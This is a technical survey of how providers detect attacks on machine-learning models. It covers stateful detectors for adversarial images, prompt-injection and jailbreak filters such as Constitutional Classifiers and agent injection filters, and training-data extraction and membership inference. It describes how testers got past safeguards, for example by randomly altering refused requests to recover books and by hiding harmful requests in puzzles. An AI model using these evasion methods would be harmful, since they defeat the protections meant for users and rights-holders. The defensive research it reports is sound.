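Frames from a fixed camera are harder to tell apart from an attack than a video of someone talking, because hardly anything changes from one frame to the next. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a way to distinguish them. Its detector groups similar queries into sequences and examines the scores the model gave them, in order.

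An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift. During an attack, the probability of "stop sign" might go 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.73, 0.65, while the scores for a camera's frames might go 0.91, 0.90, 0.92, 0.89, 0.91, with no trend. The detector takes the label of the first picture in a sequence, follows that label's score through the rest, and applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check of whether earlier values in a series help to predict later ones. The detector needs at least 15 queries. The method is still non-invasive because the scores are part of the model's output, but whoever runs the monitor needs access to them even if customers see only labels.

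Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 attack sequences and 100 sequences of successive camera stills, each 50 queries long, with Blacklight for comparison:

| Detector | Attacks flagged (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) | Camera sequences flagged (CIFAR-10, ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100, 100 | 100, 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for overall accuracy | 53, 41 | 0, 0 |
| Similarity and order of scores | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

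Tuning Blacklight removed the false alarms, but the tuned version missed about half the attacks. The theory predicts this trade-off, and the new detector avoided it by using a second kind of evidence.

In a harder test, the researchers hid attack queries among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. The new detector caught nearly all the attack queries. It had no false positives on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it wrongly flagged 6% of harmless queries on average and 9% at worst, because some pictures had similar backgrounds. Blacklight with its default settings flagged 31% and 42%. A 6% rate would be far too high for most services, although few would receive such a large share of look-alike pictures.

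The method assumes that the scores of harmless frames don't drift. That seems reasonable for a camera watching a quiet street at noon, but less so at dusk, or for a car approaching a road sign, where the classifier may become steadily more confident. It's unclear from the tests how often such drift would cause false alarms. An existing adaptive attack failed against the similarity check in every trial of up to 50,000 queries, but the tests didn't include an attacker who set out to defeat the score check.

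### Attacks prepared on a substitute model

All these detectors work only if the attacker conducts the search on the monitored service. Because adversarial examples often work on more than one model, an attacker can instead train a substitute for the same task, use it to find an adversarial example, and send only the finished picture to the real service. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect such attacks, and the later designs can't either.

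Li, Shan and colleagues tested attacks that use a substitute model, which they trained on the same CIFAR-10 pictures as the target to give the attacker a large advantage. A simple attack on the substitute produced pictures that also fooled the target 73.8% of the time. Attempts to make the target give one particular wrong label succeeded 18.8% of the time. They consider these attacks less effective than searching the target directly, especially when the target is large, because the attacker needs similar training data and a good substitute for a complicated model is expensive to train.

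If the attacker trains the substitute model on the provider's answers, the provider might notice the copying. An attacker who trains it on public photographs and labels sends the provider nothing until the adversarial example is ready, and that single picture has no near-duplicates in the store of past queries.

Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with a form of adversarial training that uses examples made on several other models. This cut the success rate of the simple attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, and of the attack aimed at a particular label from 18.8% to 1.0%. However, the training requires changing the model, and here it raised the model's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

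## Can filters on prompts and answers stop manipulation?

Filters can stop most known ways of manipulating a language model, but persistent attackers have found ways past them. Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of one large set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Filters for agents that read emails and web pages are less consistent. One caught 95% of attacks in one test but 2% in another.

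### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Someone searching for an adversarial image usually has to send many similar queries. A manipulative prompt can be ordinary text that works the first time, so the provider has to judge it by its content. Such prompts come in three common kinds:

- In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break rules that its developer trained it to follow. If a developer trained a model never to give away the endings of detective novels, a user might ask it for a letter in which the murderer apologises.
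- In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that override those of the business running the service. A visitor to a cookery site might tell its assistant to forget about food and write a poem about trains.
- In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in something the model reads on the user's behalf. If one hotel review says that assistants should answer in rhyme, a user who asks for a summary of the reviews might get a poem.

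Indirect injection is the most worrying attack on agents, because the user has done nothing wrong and the agent may be able to send money or forward files.

These attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Developers put markers around the user's message and around fetched documents, and they train the model to treat them differently, but unusual text can break this learned behavior. Liu (2026) notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that an agent can't distinguish instructions from data by position alone, so text from a tool can redirect it as easily as text from the user. A blanket rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because a user who says "follow the steps on this page" wants the model to follow them.

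### Where a filter can go

A filter placed before the model reads only the prompt. It can block a request before the model runs, but it has to do so without knowing how the model would answer. A filter placed after the model reads only the answer, regardless of the trick that produced it. Some answers are unclear without the prompt, though. "Yes, the second one, for forty minutes" could be about baking or about something dangerous. An exchange filter reads the prompt and answer together, which solves this problem but takes more computation.

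All three can work from text alone, so they are non-invasive.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its input filter and output filter are both language models that the researchers retrained to recognise harmful text.

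The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the filters should allow and block. In an example from Anthropic's post about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Listing permitted topics keeps the filters from blocking too many harmless questions about chemistry.

A model without safety training then wrote questions on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless queries from contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the rules and generate more examples.

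The output filter has to judge an answer before it is complete, because users see the words as the model writes them. After each token, it estimates the probability that the *whole* answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises this loss:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ cross-entropy(*y*, *p*ₜ)

*y* is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₜ is the filter's estimate of *y* after *t* tokens. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as *p*ₜ moves away from *y*, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. The next-token loss is the usual training objective for language models. The researchers included it, with weight λ, to keep the filter from fitting the examples too closely.

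By the end of training, *p*ₜ is the highest estimate so far rather than the latest one, because the system can't resume an answer after stopping it. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 and 0.40. The system stops the answer at the third token, and the later drop to 0.40 doesn't restart it.

### Tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak it, of whom 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers, who knew how the system was built, spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic says "over 3,000". None of the testers' 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all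 ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers therefore built a version that needed less compute and had more rules about harmless content. It focused on chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated attacks.

| Measure | Claude alone | Claude with the new filters |
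|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of real traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computation | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

Anthropic says it generated 10,000 attack prompts for this test. The paper reports a success rate of "less than 5%" and describes 5,681 attempts that used techniques the filters had not been trained on. The refusal figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, an increase that was not statistically significant.

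The 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38% figure for extra refusals describe different systems, though people often quote them together. The version that withstood the 183 testers refused nearly half of all traffic, and the version with few extra refusals had faced only automated attacks.

The public challenge of February 2025 was a harder test. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One used a method that Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, and another used one it considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It points out that participants, unlike real attackers, had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, and that it left the filters unchanged all week. In normal service,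 it could have investigated users who kept setting off the filters.

Simon Willison, who writes a weblog about software, was disappointed that Anthropic set testers the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, because a method that works on only some questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that making such a weapon takes many steps, and that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. But this calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and someone who gets nine answers from the model might find the tenth in a textbook.

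The researchers also measured how much each filter contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. Claude's own safety training let 14% succeed. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%. (The starting figure is low partly because many testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters.)

### What reading the activations adds

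Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the separate input and output filters with one exchange filter, then added a first-stage filter that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges on to it. Both changes are non-invasive. Finally, they replaced the first-stage filter with an activation probe, which reads Claude's internal calculations.

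A linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model already calculates these activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters. They average the probe's scores over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

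People tested each version with attacks on eight forbidden questions. A "serious gap" in this table is an attack that answered more than five of them in at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious gaps per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
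| Cheap filter, then exchange filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation. In the version without it, the lightweight filter read everything and accounted for about 77% of the computation. The probe removes nearly all of that. It also sends only 5.5% of traffic to the exchange filter, compared with about 10% before. Together, these changes explain the eightfold reduction in computation.

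The gain in robustness is less certain, because the rates come from very few discoveries. Testers found five serious gaps in 569,000 queries without the probe and one in 198,000 with it. Even if the probe had made no difference, they would have had about a 50% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 queries. The two systems also protected different Claude models. Better evidence comes from about 7,000 exchanges recorded during earlier human testing. On these, a probe combined with an external filter let fewer attacks through than two external filters did. The probe and the external filter tended to make different mistakes, so each could make up for some of the other's.

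Refusals rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the fairer comparison is with their own rebuilt version of the old design, which refused only 0.073% of queries.

So most of the improvement in refusals, and much of the improvement in robustness, came from changes that an outside monitor could also make. Letting the monitor read the model's internals mainly reduced the computation needed. This matters to a provider that has to check every answer, but only whoever runs the model can use the method, and the probe reads one particular model's activations.

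No tester found a universal jailbreak for the version with the probe in about 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version without it, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Getting past a filter can also make the answers worse. On a science test, Claude's score fell from 74% to 32% with one known evasion method and to 49% with another.

### Filters in service

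In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which then identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. The US government restricted foreign access to the model on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew it for about two weeks. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated both the old and new safeguards.

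*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one technique Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the filter would block a new one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

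Even before this, the filters were strict enough to annoy people. In the model's first week, the system passed a writer's question, "What is protein?", to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer.

Anthropic now also checks conversations after Claude responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each response to have Claude assess whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5's assessments identified 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful,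 and 94% of the high-priority ones.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. At a 1% false positive rate, a busy service would get more false alarms than people could review, though the ratings could still help it decide what to check next. Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other checks had missed.

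### Filters for agents that use tools

An agent's filter has to check text that doesn't look like chat. For example, when an agent changes a user's password, the tool may return a short record containing "Password updated." PIGuard, a freely available injection filter, gave that message the highest possible suspicion score.

This example comes from Liu's independent test of fifteen filters. The test used tasks from two simulated settings, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and recorded what the tools returned. None of these outputs contained an attack, so any alarm they triggered was false. Liu then planted published attack texts in the simulated data, ran the same calls again, and labelled any output that had changed as an injection. A third set of attacks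 came from BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and programming questions.

The false alarms below occurred at each filter's normal threshold. To measure detection, Liu adjusted the threshold separately for each test so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless texts.

| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks interrupted | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
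| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A filter that flags 30% of outputs interrupts well over half of all tasks, because each task involves several outputs and a single alarm stops the task. Filters that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, so testing a filter on harmless outputs gives a buyer some idea of how often it will raise false alarms elsewhere. Detection was much harder to predict, since a filter's rank on BIPIA had almost no relation to its rank on AgentDojo.

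PIGuard's training explains much of its uneven record. Its developers trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the particular attacks in Liu's main test. Its training data also included most of the τ-bench attack texts, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. This didn't help. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests. Liu found none of the test attacks in the five training sources he checked, but Horizon-Labs had been trained on the same kind of text, with instructions hidden in documents and tool responses.

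This undermines mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison of nine free filters. Liu reports that mozilla.ai judged PIGuard effective based on BIPIA's email and table tasks. Developers' own tests need similar caution. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), for example, reports 5.7% false positives for a layered defence, mostly on harmless text that reads like instructions, such as technical manuals.

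Liu also asked two general-purpose language models whether each output was trying to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. They caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent tests, fewer than the best specialised filters. No method caught more than 39% of the injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task, except PIGuard, which had been trained on similar examples.

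The real rates could be worse, because all these attacks were fixed in advance, and published filters are generally much less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

### A mathematical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fast prompt filter can protect every possible model. Given any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, the paper shows how to construct a model and a set of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

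The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working together. One type starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

answer = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, where *n* = *p* × *q*

The puzzle's maker knows the prime numbers *p* and *q*, so they can take a shortcut. For example, let *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 6. A solver has to square six times, getting 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they divide 2⁶ = 64 by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keep the remainder, 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. With a large enough *n* and *t*, the solver might need hours and the maker a fraction of a second.

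In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the answer to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but the filter doesn't.

One objection is that no sensible developer would build a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2016. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all models, but it doesn't show that a filter must fail on Claude, or how often it would.

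The theorem also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model it protects. Anthropic's 2025 prototype arguably used such filters, since they and the model they protected were all versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ball and colleagues object that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy.

The paper has a separate result for output filters, which applies even to a filter more powerful than the model. It holds only if judging whether an answer is harmful is as hard as solving one of these puzzles. That doesn't seem true of weapon instructions, which an expert can usually recognise. It may be truer of the paper's own example, a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

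## Can outsiders recover training data without being noticed?

Outsiders can do this in some cases. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can search it for training data on their own computer, where the developer can't see them. Searching a hosted model leaves more traces. In 2025, researchers needed more than 700 requests to recover nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from one of Anthropic's models. Checking whether a particular record was in the training data may take only one ordinary query, but the answer is usually unreliable for large language models.

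### Memorisation and repeated text

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise more than anyone manages to extract.

Training raises the probability that a language model gives to each next token in its training texts. The effect is small for a text that appears once, but it accumulates when the text appears thousands of times. The chance of reproducing a whole passage is the product of the chances for its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% probability, it will produce the passage about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so about 60% of the time.

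In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found a clear example of the effect of repetition. They tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates. They could extract only quotations that appear all over the internet, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

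Short matches prove little, because any good model will sometimes write a phrase like "two cups on the table". Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, researchers showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce passages from its training data word for word. In 2023, another team got ChatGPT to do the same with a repetitive prompt that disrupted its usual conversational behaviour. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with text that OpenAI had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

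Later studies recovered far more. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. They slid a 100-token window along each book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each window, and calculated the probability that it would produce the remaining 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%.

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books. But it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time made up 43% of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the researchers got the model to write out all 304 pages almost perfectly.

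To check for false matches, the researchers ran the same test on books published after Meta had trained the model. In one such novel, no passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing in the model's output.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried hosted models, between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. These were the results for the first Harry Potter book:

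| Model | Altered requests needed | Requests to continue | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a fair ranking. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

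They counted matches strictly. They found identical runs of words, joined runs separated by no more than two words, and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. They then joined pieces up to ten words apart and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had trained all four models, and none of the models could continue even its opening.

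In a disputed study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, training them further on new examples so that they would expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of other books and reported that the output reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books.

Cooper argues that this measure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, pools them over 100 attempts per excerpt, and uses summaries that may give away the book's wording. The study's breakdown by length supports much of this criticism. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but passages of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of the matched text, or less than 3% of the book.

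Coincidence and text leaked through summaries probably don't explain all the matches, since GPT-4o matched only about 7% of the text before fine-tuning. The long passages, which covered at most 68.9% of a book (Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*), are also hard to dismiss.

### Membership inference and the likelihood ratio

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as a patient's scan, tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. The attack doesn't recover any text, but it can reveal the patient's diagnosis. If the model diagnoses a particular disease and its developer trained it only on people who have that disease, anyone whose scan was in the training data has the disease.

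Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the simplest attack is to guess that a record was in the training data when the model is confident about it. This works badly because a model may also be confident about an easy example it has never seen. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore compare the model's confidence with the confidence expected for that particular record.

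The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it. They ask each shadow model about the record and convert its confidence *p* in the right answer to a score, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. This gives one curve for models trained with the record and another for models trained without it. The attacker then gets the real model's score *s* and calculates:

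Λ = (height of the "in" curve at *s*) ÷ (height of the "out" curve at *s*)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the example was in the training data. For example, suppose the scores of models trained with a certain photograph have a mean of 4, those of models trained without it have a mean of 2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The real model's confidence is 98%, so its score is log(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89.

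| Curve | Mean | Distance from 3.89 | Height at 3.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 4 | 0.11 | 0.397 |
| Not in training | 2 | 1.89 | 0.067 |

The ratio is about 6. For an easier photograph, the two means might be 4.5 and 4.2. The same score would then give a ratio of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence either way.

The chance that a record was in the training data also depends on the base rate, as with alarms about rare attackers. If only one candidate record in 100 was in the training data, a ratio of 6 means only about a 6% chance of membership. To keep false positives to 0.1% for the photograph in the table, the attacker would need a score above 5.09, or 99.4% confidence. The photograph would score that high only about 14% of the time if it had been in the model's training data.

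### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose someone checks 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the training data. An attack that is right 65% of the time on both kinds of record would correctly flag 65 of the 100, but would also wrongly flag 3,465 others. An attack that finds only 28% of the training records but has a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 28 correctly and about ten wrongly. The second attack is much more damaging to the people it identifies, because most of them really were in the training data.

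Carlini and colleagues compared the confidence attack with the likelihood-ratio attack on two collections of small photographs and one of Wikipedia text. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. Average accuracy here is for an equal mix of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%:

| Data | Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
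| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Likelihood ratio | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| Wikipedia text | Confidence | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia text | Likelihood ratio | 65.6% | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the two attacks have similar average accuracy, but only the likelihood ratio attack identifies any training examples with confidence. Newer methods are also designed to work at low false positive rates. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports improving the true positive rate at low false positive rates by over 25% compared with strong existing attacks.

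### Tests on language models

Training hundreds of shadow models is practical for small image classifiers, which take about six minutes each to train, but not for a commercial language model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead trained over 4,000 smaller language models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 128 shadow models.

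The researchers measured the chance that the attack rates a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.5. When they trained models in the usual way, with each text seen once, the result was always below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made the attack stronger here too. When they trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the result rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

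Commercial models are much larger still, so these experiments can't show how vulnerable those models are. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) says that single records leave a weaker signal as models grow and train on more data in fewer passes. Some recent attacks therefore combine many records to test whether a developer used a whole dataset. Some earlier studies reported results of around 0.8 for single records, but they counted text from before a model's training cutoff as training data and later text as unseen. An attack can do well on that test just by recognising newer text.

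Identifying a text as training data also turned out to be quite different from being able to extract it. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet Hayes and colleagues couldn't realistically extract any of them. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### What a provider's logs would show

The attacks leave very different records:

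| Attempt | Prompts in the provider's logs | Answers in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Search of downloaded weights | None | None |
| Getting past a refusal | Hundreds or thousands of garbled versions of one request | Mostly refusals or failed attempts |
| Recovering a book | Dozens or hundreds of requests to continue | Long passages of a published book |
| Extraction after fine-tuning | Plot summaries, each sent 100 times | A mixture of new text and matching passages |
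| Membership inference | One record, perhaps with a few variations | An ordinary answer or score |

The garbled requests should be easy to find because they are variations of one text, like the image searches that stateful detectors catch. But recovering training data from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not require them. Repeated requests to continue are weaker evidence of an attack, since someone using a model to write a long story may send them too. Ahmed and colleagues often sent hundreds in one run without encountering any safeguard. The providers may still have noticed, because a monitor can record an attack without blocking it.

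Most of the computation in membership inference goes into the shadow models, which run on the attacker's own machines, so the provider receives only a normal-looking query. The provider could compare queries with its training data and flag close matches, but this would also flag a student who pastes in a famous poem. An attacker who checked thousands of records would send more traffic, but each query would still look harmless.

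### Matching answers against known text

The most direct way to catch extraction is to compare the model's answers with its training data, or with a list of protected works, and block long matches. Unlike general output filters, this check doesn't involve deciding whether an answer is harmful. But an outside company monitoring someone else's model may not have the text to compare against.

It also misses altered copies. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training data. They could still extract memorised information by asking for it in a slightly different style, and in some cases without changing their prompts.

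A filter that blocks runs of 50 identical words will miss a passage with one word changed in every 40, although 97.5% of the words are the same. A provider could catch this copy by joining nearby matches, as the book study did. But matching words won't reliably catch a paraphrase. For example, "Jones, who is 42, has diabetes" and "the 42-year-old Jones is diabetic" reveal the same facts about Jones.

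Filters on deployed models have had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to Google's page about reciting copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the settings and wording made this happen less often. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for shorter answers was enough to avoid refusals. A provider could combine all the answers sent to one account before checking them, but it would have to store and compare more text.

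A filter can also leak information. If it blocks only text from the training data, a blocked answer confirms that the text was in that data, which is what an attacker wants to learn through membership inference.

### Planted markers and hidden scores

A developer can also plant random marker strings, sometimes called canaries, in the training data. A marker of 20 random letters and digits has about 10³¹ possible values, so it is practically impossible for one to appear in an answer by coincidence.

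But a marker reveals only its own leakage. The model may never memorise a string that it saw once, and an attacker can extract a customer's address without extracting the marker in the next file. Repeating the marker would make the model more likely to memorise it, but the marker would then be a poor guide to how likely the model is to leak records that appear only once. Researchers also use markers to measure memorisation before release, but Carlini and colleagues note that this requires the developer to change the training process up front.

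Limiting the scores an API returns protects better against membership inference than against extraction. The likelihood-ratio attack needs the model's confidence, which for a language model means the probabilities of the tokens in the record. Providers don't usually return these. Some attacks need only labels, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether these attacks succeed at low false positive rates. Hiding scores did not prevent the recovery of books, which needed only the text of the answers.

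### A patented detector that reads activations

A patent document, *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models*, proposes looking inside the model instead. Its system intercepts activations in one or more middle layers as the model handles a user's queries, then compares them with reference activations from the training data or an approximation of it.

The comparison uses the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For two bell curves in one dimension, with means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the usual formula is:

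distance² = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

The system calculates the distance between the queries and a reference, both for all the queries together and within each class that the model predicts. It flags a possible attack only if both distances are above their thresholds. For instance, pictures from a security camera that films an empty street all day would be far from the overall reference, which also contains people and cars. But they would be close to the reference for streets, so they wouldn't raise an alarm.

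If the training data is available, the system can also estimate which record an attacker is targeting. It flags a training record when the query's activations are closer to the record's activations than those of the record's nearest neighbours are on average. This could help against membership inference, where the query may be the training record itself. But an honest user who sent the same record would trigger the same flag, so the patent suggests acting only after repeated flags.

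This method is invasive because it reads the model's internal state. One version instead sends the queries through a smaller stand-in model and reads that model's activations, which would suit an outside monitor better if the stand-in were similar enough to the original. According to the patent, the method has significantly lower false positive rates than conventional methods, but this is not an independent test result.

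### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record, whether or not a monitor notices them trying. The developer adds randomness to training so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without that record. Formally, a training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible models:

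P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. To apply this to membership inference, let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "member". The left side is then the attack's true positive rate for that record, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. If δ is zero and the attacker allows 0.1% false positives, the limits are:

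| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
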